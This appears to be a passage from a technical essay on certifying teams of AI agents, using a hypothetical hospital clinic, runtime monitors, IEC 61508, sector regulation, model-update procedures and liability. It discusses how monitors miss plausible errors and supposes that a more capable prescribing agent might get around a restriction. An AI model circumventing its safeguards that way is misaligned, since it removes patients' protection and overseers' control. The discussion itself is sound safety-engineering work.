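On a normal morning the rate of dangerous orders is at most 1/10,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 200,000. At 10:15 the records system fails, and the interviewer announces its weaker guarantee. If the prescriber carried on as before, that limit would rise to 1/500 × 1/20, or 1 in 10,000, ten times what the hospital allows. The prescriber therefore waits for the pharmacist. If the pharmacist misses at most 1 in 20 of the allergies that the interviewer missed, the limit returns to 1 in 200,000. When the pharmacist goes home, the prescriber stops ordering.

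The hospital would have to measure the pharmacist's success on patients whose allergies the interviewer had missed, because a patient who forgot an allergy once may well forget it again. It should also make each guarantee expire after a minute or so unless the interviewer renews it. Otherwise, if the announcement of the weaker guarantee got lost, the prescriber would keep relying on the strong one.

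In *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, Kabir and Papadopoulos object that engineers can write such conditions only for situations they foresee. They propose giving each system a monitoring agent with a model of how that system can fail. When systems meet, their agents share information and assess the whole group.

In the example, three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot has all three tools but does one job at a time. If the first robot's drill breaks, that robot can no longer guarantee drilling, so the monitor reports that the current arrangement won't work but another would. The first robot swaps jobs with the third, and production resumes. If two robots could only tighten screws, no arrangement would work and the monitor would stop the cell.

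Each robot can have any combination of working tools, so the three robots have 8³ = 512 possible conditions. A fixed assignment of jobs works in 64 of them, but if the robots can swap jobs, some assignment works in 247. A certificate for one fixed assignment would therefore exclude most of the conditions in which the cell could still do its job.

The example is weaker evidence about safety, because the requirement is that the cell can finish a workpiece, and failing to finish one does not injure anybody. Kabir and Papadopoulos report six hypothetical tests, all of which gave the expected result, but the three robots, their tools and their jobs were in the model from the beginning. The monitor did not need a list of the working arrangements, but it could not have handled a fourth robot that welded.

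Neither approach can detect a false guarantee. If the supplier updates the interviewer's language model and the new version misses more allergies, the interviewer will still announce "1 in 10,000", because that figure came from tests of the old version.

### Systems that monitor their own limits

Fisher, Collins and colleagues address part of this problem with what they call self-certification. Despite the name, a certifier approves the system. The system only checks whether it is still within the limits of that approval, and takes some remedial action if it is not.

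To do this, the system needs two descriptions. A self-model describes the system's components and how each should behave. A safety model, which engineers derive from the safety case, describes the system's safety limits. For example, the self-model might specify that a sensor sends 20 readings a second. If the rate drops to 10, the system can conclude that the sensor has a fault and rely on another.

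Their main example is a drone that must report its status to its operator at least once a second. According to its self-model,

the antenna works ⇔ the drone can send and the drone can receive.

When a drone's antenna breaks, a monitor infers that the drone cannot transmit and has therefore broken the reporting rule. The drone then looks for another way to communicate or makes an emergency landing.

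The monitor's conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. A broken antenna means that the drone cannot send or cannot receive, and a drone that cannot receive could still report its status. Fisher and colleagues allow for this at the next step, where the drone checks whether only reception has failed. The error is harmless here because it makes the drone too cautious, but a similar error in the other direction would leave the drone flying outside its certified limits. Because safety cases are long documents in ordinary language, engineers have to write these monitors by hand, and someone must also check them.

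A sensor that sends wrong readings at the right rate is harder to detect than one that slows down, because the system must check the readings against a rough estimate of what they should be. Even then, a plausible error may pass. This problem is severe for language-model agents, because a wrong summary usually arrives on time and reads well.

The hospital could look for such errors by testing the interviewer every day on 200 recorded conversations with known answers. Suppose it normally gets 1 per cent of them wrong, or two a day, and an unannounced update raises the error rate to 3 per cent. If the hospital raises an alarm at six or more errors in a day, it will get a false alarm about once every two months. It will have a 55 per cent chance of detecting the change on the first day and an 80 per cent chance by the second. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 would take far more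 conversations.

Self-models, like tests of single agents, can also miss a breach of a group limit. Each agent can stay within its own limits while the group as a whole exceeds its limit, as could happen with the cloakroom robots. Somebody therefore has to run a monitor that counts across the whole group.

### What IEC 61508 recommends

Whether a certifier would accept any of these designs depends partly on the standards. The University of Edinburgh lecture quoted the IEC 61508 standard as marking artificial intelligence "Not Recommended", but this shortened the entry. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a function needs a higher level if people depend on it more heavily for their safety. For the design of software architecture, the text from IEC (1997) includes these entries:

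| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended |
| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended |

The entry on AI therefore covers only one use of AI, and it doesn't ban that use. Developers who use a technique that is "not recommended" must explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, teaches that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all, which is stricter than the table's wording.

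The entry on dynamic reconfiguration may be a bigger obstacle for a group of agents. Robots that swap jobs when a tool breaks are reconfiguring themselves, even if none of them contains any AI.

Elektra's safety bag was built with AI techniques, so it seems to fit two of the entries. The entry that recommends safety bags describes it better, because it vetoed commands and did not correct faults. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* also quotes a passage from the 2010 edition that says AI can support supervision "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system", which is close to a description of Elektra.

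Lundteigen gives good reasons for caution about machine learning. A trained program's specification is only implicit in its training data, nobody can review the program line by line, and it may behave unpredictably if the data were incomplete. These objections hardly apply to 200 readable rules, so the old entry grouped together technologies with very different risks.

The new scope in the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) clarifies the position of AI by sorting software into technology classes. Voting on the edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. BSI, the British standards body, opened a draft of the general part for comment under the same title. In that draft, the standard applies to class I software as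 it stands, but to class II only with extra requirements from a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft was less clear about class III. A large language model is unlikely to belong to class I, because engineers can't review it as they would ordinary code.

According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the new specification will cover AI inside a safety function, the use of AI to develop safety functions, and the use of conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. The clinic uses the third arrangement. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

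Railway engineers are moving more slowly. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces an April 2026 draft amendment to the European standard for railway software. The amendment adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. The committee explains that engineers normally break requirements down until they can trace each one to a piece of software. They cannot do this with a trained model, so they struggle to show how much of its behaviour their tests have covered.

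### Aviation, road vehicles and medical devices

Regulators in other industries have concentrated on AI that stays fixed after approval or changes only in ways they have agreed to. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service, which a certifier can assess as a finished design, from systems that continue to learn in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance from the same year covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not AI agents that cooperate with each other.

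In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case for an automated vehicle and lists what the case should address, but not how to argue it. A United Nations regulation on software updates deals more directly with change. It requires manufacturers to have a process for managing updates and to check, before releasing one, whether it affects anything the authorities approved.

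The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance, a maker can submit a plan that lists the planned changes to an AI model, the tests each change must pass and the likely effects on patients. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This suits a model that the maker retrains regularly on new data, but it would not suit a switch to a different language model with new abilities, because nobody could have described the effects beforehand.

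These documents each cover one aircraft system, vehicle or device and treat whatever it communicates with as part of its surroundings. None of them provides a method for certifying a team of AI agents from different makers.

### How much autonomy to certify

The hospital does not have to seek approval for a fully autonomous clinic at once. Fisher and colleagues, in their 2021 framework for certifying autonomous systems, use a scale based on how much attention the human operator must pay. Four of its levels might apply to the clinic:

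| Level | What the pharmacist does |
|---|---|
| Partial autonomy | Watches every order and is ready to intervene immediately |
| Conditional autonomy | Does other work, but responds when the clinic asks for help |
| High autonomy | Leaves the clinic alone for specified patients and drugs |
| Full autonomy | Is never needed |

A lower level does not always mean less risk, because the pharmacist is unlikely to stay alert for a dangerous order that appears only once every few days.

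Fisher and colleagues also distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope, meaning the range of tasks a system does by itself, and observe that designers often have to trade one for the other. The clinic might give its agents high autonomy for repeat prescriptions of ten common drugs and only partial autonomy for everything else. The certifier would then have a small, well-tested area to approve first.

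One proposal is to certify a system in three layers: its reactions, its rules and its principles. A self-driving car reacts when it keeps its distance from the car ahead, follows a rule when it stops at a red light, and needs principles when it has to decide whether to cross into the wrong lane to avoid a crash. Engineers can use existing standards for much of the reaction layer and formal proofs of an agent's decisions for the rules. They have much less developed methods for certifying principles.

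Agents in a group may also disagree about which layer applies. In an emergency, the prescriber might decide that saving a life justifies ordering a drug before the allergy list is complete, while the interviewer continues its usual questions and the pharmacy rejects the order. The two crews at Überlingen had a similar problem when each followed a different authority. A certifier should ask who can declare an exception and how the other agents find out.

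### What a model update should trigger

IEC's 1997 text also recommends what engineers should do after they modify software:

| Step | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what the change affects | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Check the changed module again | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Check the other modules it affects | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
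| Validate the whole system again | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |

In conventional software, the first step can save a lot of work by showing that a change affects only a few modules. It saves much less in a group of agents that exchange prose. A new interviewer may choose different words, and the diagnostician and the prescriber may then respond differently, even though neither agent has changed. The hospital should therefore validate the whole clinic after any change of language model. In the software part of the third edition, IEC has added requirements on regression testing, which means repeating old tests to see whether a change has broken anything.

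A system's record of past use also loses value as evidence when the system changes. Lundteigen explains that engineers can sometimes justify a device with less redundancy by pointing to its record in use, and cites a suggested minimum of 30 million hours. A thousand devices would need 3.4 years to reach that, and an upgrade can invalidate the data. If a supplier updated its language model every six months, a thousand clinics running it day and night would collect only about 4.4 million hours on each version.

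A sensible procedure for the clinic would have these steps:

1. The supplier announces the update and keeps the old version available, so that the hospital chooses when to switch.
2. The hospital asks what the new model can do that the old one could not, and looks for new hazards.
3. It repeats the joint tests with planted allergies and false histories, using all the agents together.
4. The new model handles real patients' data in parallel with the old one, but nobody acts on its orders.
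5. The new model takes over for a few patients, and the hospital goes back to the old one if errors exceed a limit set beforehand.

The second step is still necessary when the new model gets better test results, because a more capable prescriber might find a way around a restriction that its predecessor never tested. An improvement in accuracy can therefore weaken the evidence for the safeguards. The earlier tests of the blocking program still count, as long as the program and its permissions are unchanged.

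Changes such as a new instruction in an agent's prompt, a new tool, a new group of patients or a change in who reports to whom need the same treatment, even if no model has changed. The railway committee's advice on software tools is also useful here. It recommends recording the version of every evolving model, data set and outside service, and keeping local copies where possible. Without these records, the hospital could not establish which version of the clinic its certificate describes.

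### Who answers for the group

Suppose three different companies make the three agents, and a patient who is allergic to penicillin is given it. The interviewer's maker shows that its agent recorded everything the patient mentioned, the prescriber's maker shows that its agent followed the list it received, and the diagnostician's maker shows that its agent never handled allergies. All three companies may be right even though the patient was injured.

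The University of Edinburgh lecture discussed this difficulty two decades ago. It called the legal position unclear and warned that neither the usual medical defence (that the patient would have died anyway) nor an appeal to several layers of protection would work. Kabir and Papadopoulos describe the engineering side of the problem. When systems from different makers meet, there is no overall specification, and usually none of them has authority over the others.

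Legislators have begun to respond in two ways. One is to make a single organisation responsible for the whole product. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car must have an authorised entity that answers for how the car drives, whoever made its sensors and software.

The other is to let the injured person claim from several makers. The EU's new product liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can demand full compensation from any of them, and the companies divide the cost among themselves. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must also consider how it could foreseeably affect, or be affected by, products connected to it. A maker may therefore find it harder to argue that its agent worked perfectly in isolation.

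A certificate needs someone who can prevent an accident, whereas liability rules decide who pays after one. For a closed clinic this should be the hospital, because only the hospital can choose the agents, refuse an update and shut everything down. To keep the certificate up to date, it needs agreements with suppliers that give it advance notice of changes, access to each agent's logs and the right to keep an old version.

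An open group has no such owner, but some control is still possible, as in aviation. Authorities certify each aircraft, license its crew and set the rules that everyone in the airspace must follow, without deciding which aircraft will be over Europe on a given night. The operator of an open network of agents could likewise set terms of admission, such as a verified identity, fixed message formats and guarantees that expire. Each maker would be responsible for its agent's guarantees, and the operator for the rules. They would also have to agree who is responsible if someone is harmed even though every agent kept its guarantees and everyone followed the rules.
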